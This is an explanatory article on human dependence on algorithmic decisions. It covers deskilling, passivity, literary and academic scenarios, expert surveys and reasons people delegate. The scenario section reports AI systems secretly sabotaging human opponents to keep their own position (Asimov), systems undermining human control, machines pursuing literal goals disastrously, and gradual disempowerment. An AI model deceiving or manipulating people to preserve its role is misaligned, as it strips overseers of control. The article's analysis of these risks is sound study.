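# Human passivity and dependence on algorithmic decision-making: long-run social scenarios

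## What does it mean for a society to depend on algorithmic decisions?

A person, an organisation or a whole society depends on algorithmic decision-making when giving up the computer systems that decide for it would cause serious harm. The decisions may be small, such as which road to take home, or large, such as who gets a loan or which patient a doctor sees first. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect people to hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer decide well on their own or no longer want to. They usually expect this to happen slowly, without a single turning point. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, traces the process to "countless small decisions to delegate cognitive tasks to AI".

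The literature often uses one name for several conditions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, has a single category, "loss of human agency and autonomy", for people who delegate key decisions, feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled". Someone can have one of these conditions without the others, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

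### Delegation, dependence, deskilling and passivity

Delegation here means letting a system make a decision, or accepting its advice without checking it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses a narrower definition that includes a transfer of authority and responsibility. A driver who obeys a navigation system's instruction to turn left does not meet that definition, because the driver remains responsible for a crash. The turn still counts as delegation here because the driver's own judgement played no part in it.

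Cognitive offloading is broader than delegation because it includes any use of something outside the head, such as a notebook or a chatbot, to reduce mental effort. A person who leaves arithmetic to a calculator may still notice an absurd answer. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that offloading can help as long as the user keeps evaluating the result. They contrast this with "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting a system's answer with little or no thought. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 participants reasoning problems and the option of consulting an AI assistant, whose accuracy they varied. Accurate advice raised scores, and faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made participants more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

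Dependence, as defined above, is how difficult or harmful it would be to stop using algorithmic decisions. Deskilling is the decline of a skill that people no longer practice because a system does the work. Passivity is the loss of the will to decide and act, or of the habit of doing so, though a passive person may still be able to do both.

Navigation by car or ship shows how distinct these conditions are. A driver who has lived in a city for thirty years and follows the phone's directions to avoid traffic is only delegating. If the battery dies, the driver goes home from memory and loses ten minutes.

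People can also depend heavily on a device without losing the related skill. A widely used questionnaire, described in *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, measures how often people use satellite navigation separately from whether they feel anxious or get lost without it. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that the healthy older drivers who depended most on the device rated their own sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of navigation. A possible explanation, given in the study, is that these drivers developed their abilities before such devices became common. Dependence is clearer in a harbour, where a ship's officer may check every satellite position against the chart, and so delegate nothing, but the ship's distress equipment and the port's operations still need the signal.

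In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) report evidence of deskilling. They tested 50 regular drivers on virtual navigation tasks and found that those with more lifetime experience of GPS had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later and again found an effect of GPS use, though this is a very small sample. The correlation in the larger group could reflect lack of practice, which is one explanation that *How is GPS used?* considers, but people who navigate badly may also use GPS more. An experiment that Freire and colleagues cite avoids this problem. It found that drivers with spoken and visual guidance were afterwards worse at orienting themselves and recognising the route than drivers with paper maps. However, it measured how much people learned on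 one journey, not whether they lost an ability they already had. Even real deskilling need not make people dependent on GPS, since someone who no longer remembers the layout of a city can use a paper map.

A passive driver might keep every navigational skill but stop choosing, always taking the suggested road to the suggested restaurant. *How is GPS used?* reports studies in which people who depended more on GPS were also less inclined to explore their surroundings, which is consistent with passivity but doesn't show what caused what. A person can also be dependent, and perhaps deskilled, without being passive. For example, a tourist with no sense of direction may happily wander through a strange city because the phone will always lead back to the hotel.

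*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) presents a mathematical model that treats competence and reliance as separate quantities. Competence is measured as the performance that remains when someone takes the tool away, and reliance is the tendency to hand a step of the task to the tool. Each runs from 0 to 1, and each affects the other over time. Krakauer contrasts a map, which leaves its user with knowledge, with satellite navigation, which computes the route out of sight and issues commands.

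### Kinds of system

Algorithms differ greatly in how much of a decision they take over. The simplest is a fixed rule written by a programmer, such as "choose the shortest road". Anyone who can read the rule can predict what it will do. A trained predictor learns from examples instead. It might use records of past journeys to estimate how long each road will take. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, modern AI models also learn from data rather than from hand-written instructions, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

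A recommender ranks the options and displays a few, from which the person still chooses. A chatbot gives advice in ordinary language, with reasons, on almost any subject. An agent takes actions itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) contrasts a system that answers a question and stops with one that selects the steps, carries them out, examines the result and continues without needing approval at every stage. An agent asked to arrange a trip might book the train, pay for it and rebook when the train is late.

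Many products combine several of these functions, so the labels describe ways of working more than separate machines. The differences matter because they affect when a person can step in. A driver given a predicted travel time still has to decide what to do, while a traveller using an agent may see only the finished booking. Satellite navigation replaces practice at one skill, whereas a chatbot can take over part of the work of writing, planning and weighing evidence, which limits what we can infer about chatbots from studies of drivers.

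### The argument as a chain

The long-run scenarios, which the next section describes by name, differ in their details. Most of them rest on some version of the following five claims:

1. Systems come to make most decisions better than people do, or more cheaply.
2. People therefore delegate most of their decisions.
3. Their ability to decide, and their wish to, decline.
4. The decline does not correct itself.
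5. The result is bad.

All five steps must hold for the conclusion to follow, so a critic needs to refute only one. One critic may reply that many decisions depend on a person's own values, where "better" has no clear meaning. Another may expect people to keep the choices they care about and hand over only the tedious ones. A third may accept all the delegation but argue that people will use the time they save to learn other skills. A fourth may accept every step but the last and deny that the outcome is bad, since most people already depend on farmers and surgeons without feeling diminished.

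The argument is also easier to doubt because it needs all five claims to be true. If, for illustration, each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that, for AI catastrophes generally, evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. But one false claim would defeat only this argument. Even if skills did recover after twenty years, their loss might still have been harmful during that time.

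Much depends on the claim that the decline in skill does not correct itself. People who miss a skill can ordinarily practise it again, so the claim needs an explanation of what stops them. In the model that Krakauer proposes, people turn to a tool more as their competence slips, which makes it slip further. Making the tool scarcer then restores the skill only once availability falls far below the level at which the skill collapsed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a similar pressure on whole economies, where everyone needs more AI to keep up once AI-managed operations set the pace. Both are proposed mechanisms, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the idea that losses of individual autonomy could add up to society-wide effects "highly speculative". It also notes that researchers lack methods for detecting such effects.

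Unlike the others, the final claim, that a life with few decisions is a worse life, is partly a question of value. Surveys and experiments can show whether people delegate, forget and recover, but two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether such a life is worse.

### Comfortable and fragile endings

If the first four claims are true and a society has become dependent, two quite different outcomes are still possible. In the comfortable outcome, the systems keep working. Food arrives, trains run, medical decisions are as good as ever or better, and people have little left to decide. In the fragile outcome, the systems fail or someone disables them, and a population that has lost the relevant skills has to cope without them.

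Satellite navigation is already a small-scale example of the fragility that dependence creates. Britain relies almost entirely on satellites, chiefly the American GPS, for positioning, navigation and timing, according to the UK government's *Positioning, Navigation and Timing* guidance. On 1 October 2026, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency told shipowners, ports and yacht crews to make sure they could operate without satellites, because jamming and false signals had become much more common. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports an official 2023 estimate that a seven-day outage would cost the British maritime industry £1.5 billion, including £1.31 billion for ports and £183 million for shipping. Relearning how to plot a course by hand would therefore prevent only part of the loss, because much of the dependence lies in equipment and procedures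 on shore.

The same population, with the same skills and habits, could end in breakdown or in lasting comfort, depending on how reliable its systems turn out to be, and nobody can be sure of that in advance. Backup systems and regular drills make a fragile society safer, but they do little about the comfortable outcome, in which nothing breaks. Anyone who objects to that outcome has to explain what is wrong with it even though the systems work.

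Some dependence is acceptable. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes the term "governable dependence" for reliance that people can observe, that suits their role, and that preserves the abilities they still need. A ferry passenger can safely forget how to navigate, but the officer who must take over if the navigation system fails needs that skill to be more than nominally in charge.

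### Takeover and permanent loss of influence

A society can come to depend on algorithmic decisions without any AI system being hostile. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 assessment, distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions and then stop overseeing them. They may stop because the systems are too fast or too opaque to follow, or because they have come to trust them. Competition can also push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. The scenarios of dependence involve passive loss of control, which the 2025 report notes researchers have studied very little.

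Dependence also falls well short of permanent disempowerment, though the two often appear together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) defines people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only when people have lost both their influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of getting it back. Britain, for example, depends on GPS, but its government can still pay for alternatives, order ships to carry other equipment and change its mind later.

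A population that is still skilled, energetic and eager to decide could also lose its influence. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, people lose influence because machines outcompete them as workers and decision-makers, so the economy and the state no longer need their participation. This could happen even while people became better off in absolute terms, as their share of economic influence shrank. Deskilling and passivity might make such a loss easier to bring about and harder to reverse, but that link needs a separate argument.

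A separate concern is that self-updating AI systems could steer social life even where people remain capable of deciding for themselves, because these systems learn from behaviour they have helped to change. A system is self-updating when its earlier versions influence the data or work that goes into later ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers already use feedback from users to revise systems they have released.

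## Which long-run scenarios have been described, and what does each assume?

Long before computers existed, writers imagined populations that had given up deciding for themselves. Their scenarios differ in who makes the decisions, whether those decisions serve the people affected, why people accept the arrangement and how it ends. Some of the best known are fiction. A story can make an idea clear and explore its consequences, but it is not evidence that anything like it will happen.

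### Benevolent guardians

In *Democracy in America*, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1840 that the oppression a society of equals had to fear was a government that looked after people too well. He observed that the Roman emperors could rob or kill whom they liked, but most of their subjects rarely felt it because no emperor had the means to supervise daily life across an empire. A modern state would have those means, and its rulers would behave like guardians and "degrade men without tormenting them". He pictured a crowd of similar, isolated citizens, each absorbed in family and small pleasures, under an "immense and tutelary power" that provides for their security, supplies their needs and directs their work. This power resembles a parent's, except that it keeps people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood.

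In Tocqueville's account, people accept guardianship because they want both to be led and to stay free, and electing their guardians seems to satisfy both wishes. He preferred an elected guardian to an unelected one, but he did not think an occasional vote could make up for obedience in everything else. He feared control over small matters more than control over large ones, because commands on great questions are rare and affect few people, whereas petty rules get in everyone's way every day, until people tire of using their own will. Once they become passive, they also lose the ability to think and act independently.

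He did not expect this gentle servitude to last, at least where people still voted. Citizens who had lost the habit of governing themselves would choose bad rulers, and the nation would then either build freer institutions or submit to a single master. He also thought that associations, elected local bodies, courts and a free press could protect people's independence. The earliest of these scenarios therefore gives a reason to doubt the fourth claim in the chain, that the decline does not correct itself.

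In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, supercomputers called Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. When small errors appear, Stephen Byerley, the elected head of the world government, suspects that an anti-Machine movement is disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to suppress it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines made the errors on purpose. They have concluded that humanity needs them, so they have slightly damaged their opponents' careers and businesses, secretly, to avoid provoking resistance. Byerley is horrified. Calvin replies that humanity never controlled its future, which scarcity and economic forces had always determined, and that the Machines can at least end war.

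In Asimov's story, people still hold elections and run companies, but they can no longer change society's course. They don't have to become lazy or incompetent for this to happen. The Machines are benign, but they act to protect their own position, so the story is closer to "active" loss of control than to a drift into dependence. It also makes the large assumption that there is a good of humanity as a whole and that a machine could calculate it. Two thought experiments, the Whispering Earring and the experience machine, isolate the question of what people so well cared for lack.

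### Lost know-how

E. M. Forster (1909), in *The Machine Stops*, imagined a system that looks after everyone and then breaks down. Each person lives alone in a small underground room, presses buttons for food, music, a bath or a bed, and talks to friends through a glowing plate. Travel is possible but unpopular. When a passenger drops a book on the way to an airship, he feels his arm muscles to see how they have failed him instead of picking it up.

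In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", nobody seized power. A Central Committee announces changes but does not cause them. The people who understood the whole Machine have died, leaving full directions, and each of their successors has mastered only a portion. As people learn their own duties better, they understand less of their neighbours'. The authorities abolish the respirators needed to visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds except a few lecturers. People then begin to worship the Machine, although in theory they still regard it as a human tool.

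The breakdown is gradual at first. Gasping noises spoil the music, the bath water starts to stink and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People complain bitterly about each fault, then get used to it. The committee responsible for repairs forwards their complaints and finally admits that the repair equipment itself needs repair. Amid talk of emergency measures, the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn the workings of the central power station, which is in France. Then communications fail worldwide, followed by light and air. The underground population dies, but a few outcasts survive on the surface.

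In Forster's story, decline goes uncorrected because people lower their standards as fast as the service deteriorates. There are limits to this, since his characters stop noticing the bad music but cannot get used to having no beds. The catastrophe therefore requires every fault that people won't tolerate to occur after the last person who could have fixed it has gone. A real society might be luckier and have a serious failure early, which would give it a reason to train repairers again.

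The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who discusses Forster's story, describes a scenario in which people lose their know-how even though the machines keep working. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he calls this enfeeblement. Until now each generation has had to learn from the last how to run a civilization, because written knowledge is useless until someone understands it. Russell estimates that this has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning in total. Once machines can both store the knowledge and act on it, people no longer have a practical reason to teach it to their children, and a society that stopped teaching it would find it hard to start again. Borrowing an image from the animated film *WALL-E*, Russell compares people in this scenario to passengers on an endless cruise, on a ship run by machines.

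In Russell's scenario, a young person may reasonably see no point in ten years of medical training when a machine already knows more medicine. If everyone reasons this way, humanity loses an ability that no one chose to give up. This can happen without people being especially foolish or machines being hostile or badly designed. Russell allows that good machines might recognize the danger and insist that people do more for themselves, but he expects short-sighted people to disagree. He therefore looks for a cultural remedy more than a technical one.

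In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside describe a similar outcome as part of a race between companies and between states. In their scenario, a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses to a faster rival that does not. Each decision handed to AI also makes the world faster and more complicated, so the only practical way to cope is to hand over more. People then have little incentive to learn, and eventually they no longer understand how their civilization works. Russell's version depends mainly on what people want to learn, whereas here a person might be eager to keep practising but find that no employer can afford it. The argument about gradual disempowerment, already mentioned, develops the competitive side much further.

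### Dependence that nobody dares to end

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign, wrote one of the most quoted arguments that people will eventually depend on machines. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, recalls in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a Wired magazine essay, that he read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning who had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the bombings criminally insane but "saw some merit in the reasoning".

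Kaczynski assumes that machines can do everything better than people can. He thinks people would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, not that people would deliberately surrender power or that machines would seize it. Meanwhile, society would grow so complex that nobody could intelligently make the decisions that kept it running. By then people would be unable to switch the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide". He declines to guess what the machines would then do.

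Kaczynski also considers a scenario in which people keep control, but a tiny elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, and a more humane one might reduce the birth rate until the rest died out. A kind-hearted elite would feed everybody, supply wholesome hobbies and send the dissatisfied for "treatment". People under this last elite would live much like Tocqueville's citizens, except that they could not vote. Kaczynski compares them to domestic animals and says they might be happy but would certainly not be free.

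Unusually, the argument about drift does not depend on anyone losing a skill. A population as able and energetic as today's would be just as dependent on machines if its problems had become too complex for it to handle. The argument does assume that the decisions are so interdependent that people cannot take back some of them and leave the rest to machines. Kaczynski asserts this without demonstrating it, and Britain's reliance on GPS is small-scale evidence against it, since a government can replace one system while the others keep running.

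Joy attributed the danger to complex systems, in which many parts interact and changes have unintended consequences. He also took his worries to the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis. Responding to Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, and he seemed at peace with this. In Kaczynski's argument, gradual change is part of the problem, because nobody faces a single decision about whether to become dependent.

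### Algorithms that know people better than they know themselves

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a reason for delegating even the most personal choices. He describes a view he calls Dataism, which holds that organisms are algorithms and societies are data-processing systems. On this view, a free market spreads the processing among millions of buyers and sellers, while a planned economy concentrates it in one place. People once looked to gods for authority, and modern humanism moved it to human feelings, on the assumption that people know their own wishes best. If an algorithm with enough data comes to know those wishes better, that reason for trusting one's own feelings no longer holds.

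Harari illustrates the change with the navigation app Waze. It begins as an oracle, which gives the best road when a driver asks for it. It becomes an agent when the driver enters a destination and lets it steer. Once nearly everybody relies on it, it can't show every driver an empty road, because the road would fill up at once. It becomes a sovereign when it has to select which drivers to show the road to. The change results from many ordinary choices that each shorten a journey, and no one votes for it or notices it happening.

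Harari raises the possibility that algorithms might manage most people's lives while a small upgraded elite keeps some importance, and that a civilization that valued the flow of data above all else might eventually treat humans as humans have treated other animals. At the end of the book, he asks whether organisms really are only algorithms. The reasoning has a further gap, because being able to predict very accurately which job someone will accept does not give an algorithm any standing to say which job that person ought to want. It would gain that authority only if people came to treat prediction as sufficient.

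### Machines that do what people asked for

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, doubted that handing choices to machines would be restful. He wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) to warn against the "purely selfish exploitation" of machines in work that only people had done before. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he suggested that many people would hand over a grave decision to escape the blame for it. An official can leave the choice to a device that seems objective and that no one fully understands, just as shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide who gets eaten.

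Wiener's main objection was that machines carry out instructions literally. In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Wiener expected learning machines to grant wishes in the same way. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory as the rules define it, even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the definition includes survival. People usually catch such mistakes by watching the intermediate results and changing course in time, but they can't do this with a machine they cannot inspect until it has finished. He added that fail-safe devices protect mainly against dangers that somebody has already recognised.

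Wiener concluded from this that automation would demand more thought from people, because they would have to state their purposes far more exactly than before. He did not expect the future to be "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves waited on people. For translation and medical diagnosis, he wanted machines to offer possibilities and human experts to judge them. Part of this is dated, since many people now use machine translation without an expert checking it, and Wiener himself allowed that a translating machine might eventually need little human help. His point about goals still applies to the comfortable scenarios, because Russell's passengers and Asimov's citizens can relax only if someone has already solved the problem of telling the machines what people want.

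### What canvassed experts expected

Two large canvassings give some idea of which futures experts find believable. In the summer of 2022, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technologists, executives, officials and academics whether by 2035 AI systems would be designed so that people could easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. In the resulting report, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), 56 per cent answered no and 44 per cent yes. The question concerned design, so a respondent who expected companies to build manipulative products and one who expected governments to impose automated decisions could both have answered no. Neither answer implies that people will lose skills or stop caring.

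In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the futurist Jamais Cascio predicted that in 2035 people would most often believe, wrongly, that they were in control. They would choose freely, but only among options the system had already narrowed. Less often, people would know they were not in control and be content, because they had seen machines make better decisions. For 2045, he described a full version of this contented world and added, "It works out." Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, thought such trust was misplaced because AI systems will always work for someone other than the user. He wrote that their owners would allow people "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity".

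Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a professor in Israel, told Pew Research Center that he expected people to keep control in some areas and lose it in others. Companies would compete to sell personal assistants that fit each user's values, while machines would run public policy on their own with general approval. He noted that many people throughout history have been happy to leave important decisions to a god, a king or experts. Jeremy Foote, who studies online communities, found it hard to imagine people giving up their agency when they are so inventive in extending it. Robert Atkinson, the head of a technology think tank, argued that no one would buy a system that did not improve people's lives. Atkinson's argument is a reasonable reply to Saffo but a weaker one to Tocqueville or Russell, who describe arrangements that people are glad to have.

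*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports on a survey that Elon University ran between December 2025 and February 2026. The university invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 responded. Of the respondents, 82 per cent expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Fifty-six per cent thought that AI, once that advanced, would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and another 24 per cent said nearly half. This wording is broad, since a weather forecast influences a decision without making it. Forty-five per cent thought people would be only a little resilient to such change, or not resilient at all.

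Many respondents wrote that most people would accept AI's influence passively and so would feel no need for resilience, but Anderson and Rainie do not say how many respondents wrote this. Only a third of respondents expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI systems, while 31 per cent expected the reverse and another third expected an even balance.

One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, a chapter of essays from the same project, called the likely state "happy addiction". Rosalie Day, a technology entrepreneur, instead thought most people would respond with a "despondent shrug". Cascio, who had imagined wise machines four years earlier, now foresaw "a world of getting by", in which AI is just good enough and entertainment plentiful enough for people to put up with it. None of the older scenarios ends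 quite this way, with neither collapse nor real comfort. The writer Maggie Jackson also named complacency as the biggest danger, but observed that people commonly adopt a new technology without much thought at first and use it more deliberately later. If AI follows that pattern, studies of its early users will overstate the long-run problem.

Both canvassings used non-random samples, as their organisers state, so the percentages describe only the people who replied. They can't show a trend either, because the questions changed. *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), a survey of the American public by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found similar unease. Nearly two-thirds of adults thought AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking, while daily users also said they found it satisfying and useful. People may be accepting a technology whose general effects they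 dislike, or they may expect the harm to affect other people.

### What each scenario needs from the system

The table sets out the assumptions of the main scenarios. Kaczynski has two rows because he describes two different holders of power.

| Scenario | Who decides | Whom the decisions serve | Why people accept it | How it ends | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tocqueville, 1840 | An elected central government | Citizens' comfort, at the cost of their independence | They want to be led and to feel free | Loss of will, then freer institutions or a single master | Succeed |
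| Forster, 1909 | The Machine, with committees that do not understand it | Everyone, until it decays | Comfort, habit and finally worship | Breakdown and mass death | Succeed for generations, then fail |
| Asimov, 1950 | Four Machines | Humanity as a whole | Prosperity, and ignorance of what the Machines are doing | Lasting peace without human control | Succeed |
| Wiener, 1964 | Machines with badly stated goals | The goal as stated | They want to avoid thought and blame | Possible disaster | Work as built, towards the wrong goal |
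| Kaczynski's drift, in Joy, 2000 | Machines | Unknown | Better results, then no alternative | People cannot switch the machines off | Succeed |
| Kaczynski's elite, in Joy, 2000 | A tiny group of people | That group | The rest have no power to refuse | Extermination, dying out or life as domestic animals | Succeed |
| Harari, 2016 | Algorithms that know each person well | Users at first, later perhaps the flow of data | The advice keeps proving right | Individual choice loses its authority | Succeed |
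| Russell, 2019 | Machines | The passengers | Learning seems pointless | Enfeeblement in comfort | Succeed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | AI systems that rival firms and states deploy | Whoever is competing | Competition and convenience | Enfeeblement and loss of effective control | Succeed |

Forster's scenario is the only one here that assumes the system breaks down. In Wiener's, the machine runs perfectly, but the people who instructed it made a mistake. All the others assume a system that works well enough for people to go on relying on it. Better engineering that prevents a breakdown like Forster's also makes Russell's ending more likely, because it removes the small failures that give people a reason to keep practising. The objection that AI is too unreliable for people to depend on counts against Russell's and Harari's scenarios, but lends some support to Wiener's and Forster's.

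The scenarios also differ in how much they assume people will change. Those of Forster, Russell, and Hendrycks and colleagues assume that people lose their know-how, and Tocqueville's assumes that they lose their will. Asimov's and Kaczynski's assume neither, because in them machines would control people who were still fully capable. Harari's assumes only that people trust the algorithm more than themselves. Proof that people keep their skills while using AI would therefore count heavily against Russell's scenario but hardly at all against Kaczynski's.

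## Why would people hand over decisions that they could make themselves?

Most of the long-run scenarios depend on people willingly handing over decisions, including many they could make themselves. They might do so because a system gives better results or saves effort. Overruling it may also expose them to blame, its advice may appear before they ask for it, and people who refuse it may lose out to people who don't. These are ordinary motives that don't require anyone to be lazy or foolish, and only the first, getting better results, depends on the system being better than the person.

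### Better results

Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows how people can get better results by delegating part of a decision. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with one that used AI. According to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

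epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), a summary for doctors, gives the results for 105,915 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. Cancers that came to light between screenings were slightly rarer in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but a difference that small could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, without a significant rise in false positives. A clinic that kept the old method to protect its radiologists' independence would need far more of their time, in a speciality that is short of staff, and would probably miss more cancers.

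The radiologists in this trial delegated less than the figures might suggest, because every image was still read by at least one of them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown a higher detection rate, and finds no evidence that would justify replacing radiologists.

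Forecasting has changed faster. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points more than nine times in ten. The organisers of ForecastBench, another comparison of people and machines, concluded in July 2026 that AI models had probably matched the best human forecasters.

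Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the Metaculus comparison, so some professionals still have reason to trust themselves. But most people who wonder whether a bill will pass or a company will fail are not professional forecasters, and a bot that nearly matches professionals will probably do better than they would. They have to choose the bot with some care, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A forecast also settles only part of a decision, because someone who knows that a bill will probably pass still has to decide whether to support it.

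### When checking costs more than the errors

Checking a system's advice every time is often not worth the trouble. Suppose an office clerk handles 1,000 invoices a year and a system recommends paying or querying each one. Checking a recommendation takes three minutes, or £1 of the clerk's time. The system is wrong about one invoice in a hundred, and each mistake costs £30 to put right. Checking every invoice would cost £1,000 and save at most £300. The clerk does better to accept every recommendation unchecked, even knowing that about ten are wrong.

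In general, a check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the mistake, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the cost of the check. For the clerk, even a perfect check saves an average of only 30p (0.01 × 1 × £30) and costs £1.

Now suppose the system improves until it is wrong about only one invoice in a thousand, but each mistake sends £5,000 to a fraudster. Approving everything unread now loses an average of £5,000 a year, while checking everything still costs £1,000. The clerk should check, even though the system makes a tenth as many mistakes as before. Checking would be worthwhile even if it caught only half of the frauds, because it would still save an average of £2,500 a year.

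The clerk will tend to learn the opposite from experience. With one mistake per thousand invoices, there is a 37 per cent chance that a whole year will pass without any. A clerk who has spent fifty hours checking and found nothing will naturally suspect that the checks are a waste of time, and may start to skim. If skimming takes half the time and catches fewer than one fraud in ten, the checks do cost more than they save. And if the firm bears the £5,000 loss while the clerk gives up the three minutes, the clerk has a reason to stop checking even when the firm would want the checks to continue.

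Checking selectively can solve much of the problem. If only the fifty largest invoices could lead to a £5,000 loss, checking those would cost £50 a year, and the clerk could safely delegate the rest. This works only if people can tell in advance which decisions are dangerous.

A salesman interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) said that he would accept a chatbot's answer if it had a small chance of being wrong and a mistake would do little harm, because then "it's worth the risk". His rule is sensible if he estimates both the chance of error and the harm correctly, but he can learn little about either from how fluent the answer is.

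### Blame, defaults and competition

Wiener suggested that people hand over grave decisions to escape the blame for them. This also applies to people who keep the formal right to decide. A doctor who overrules a system and is wrong has to explain the decision, while one who makes an equally bad mistake by following the system can point to its recommendation. Even a doctor with slightly better judgement than the system might therefore follow it.

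This argument assumes that people have to answer for departing from the recommendation. If they have to answer for the result instead, the effect can reverse. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, cite earlier research on automated aids by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people were less likely to rely on the aids uncritically when they were accountable for accuracy. Fear of blame could therefore make doctors either more careful or more obedient, depending on what their hospital investigates after a mistake.

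Defaults can lead people to delegate decisions without choosing to. Search engines now often show an AI summary to people who only wanted a list of pages, and writing programs suggest the next sentence before the writer has thought of one. To form their own opinion first, people have to ignore an answer already on the screen. Reading that answer is not yet delegation, but continuing to think about a question that seems settled takes some effort.

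Competition can push people to use AI even when they would rather do the work themselves. A woman in Singapore told Beacock and colleagues that AI had improved her emails and her preparation for meetings, and she credited it with her higher pay and greater respect from male colleagues. If she is right, a colleague who writes every email unaided is now at a disadvantage. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Such teams could win because they are faster, even if their work is less faithful to the values of their human members. Competition between whole institutions may add to this pressure.

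### Experiments with wrong advice

When advice is good, following it looks the same whether people have thought about it or not, so researchers have given people advice that was deliberately wrong. In the experiments on cognitive surrender mentioned earlier, Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Hidden instructions made the assistant, a version of ChatGPT, give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

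In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. Those with access opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 93 per cent of the time and wrong advice 80 per cent of the time. People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with access solved 71 per cent when the chatbot was set to give correct advice and 32 per cent when it was set to give wrong advice. Average confidence was 77 out of 100 with access and 65 without.

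Many participants did not notice bad advice, but these results do not show that they were foolish to ask for it. The chatbot was right about half the time, slightly more often than participants were on their own. People with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, averaged over both kinds, so having it did not lower their overall score. Shaw and Nave say that surrender can be reasonable when the system is better than the person. The danger is that people who follow advice without examining it cannot tell when the system is no longer better than they are.

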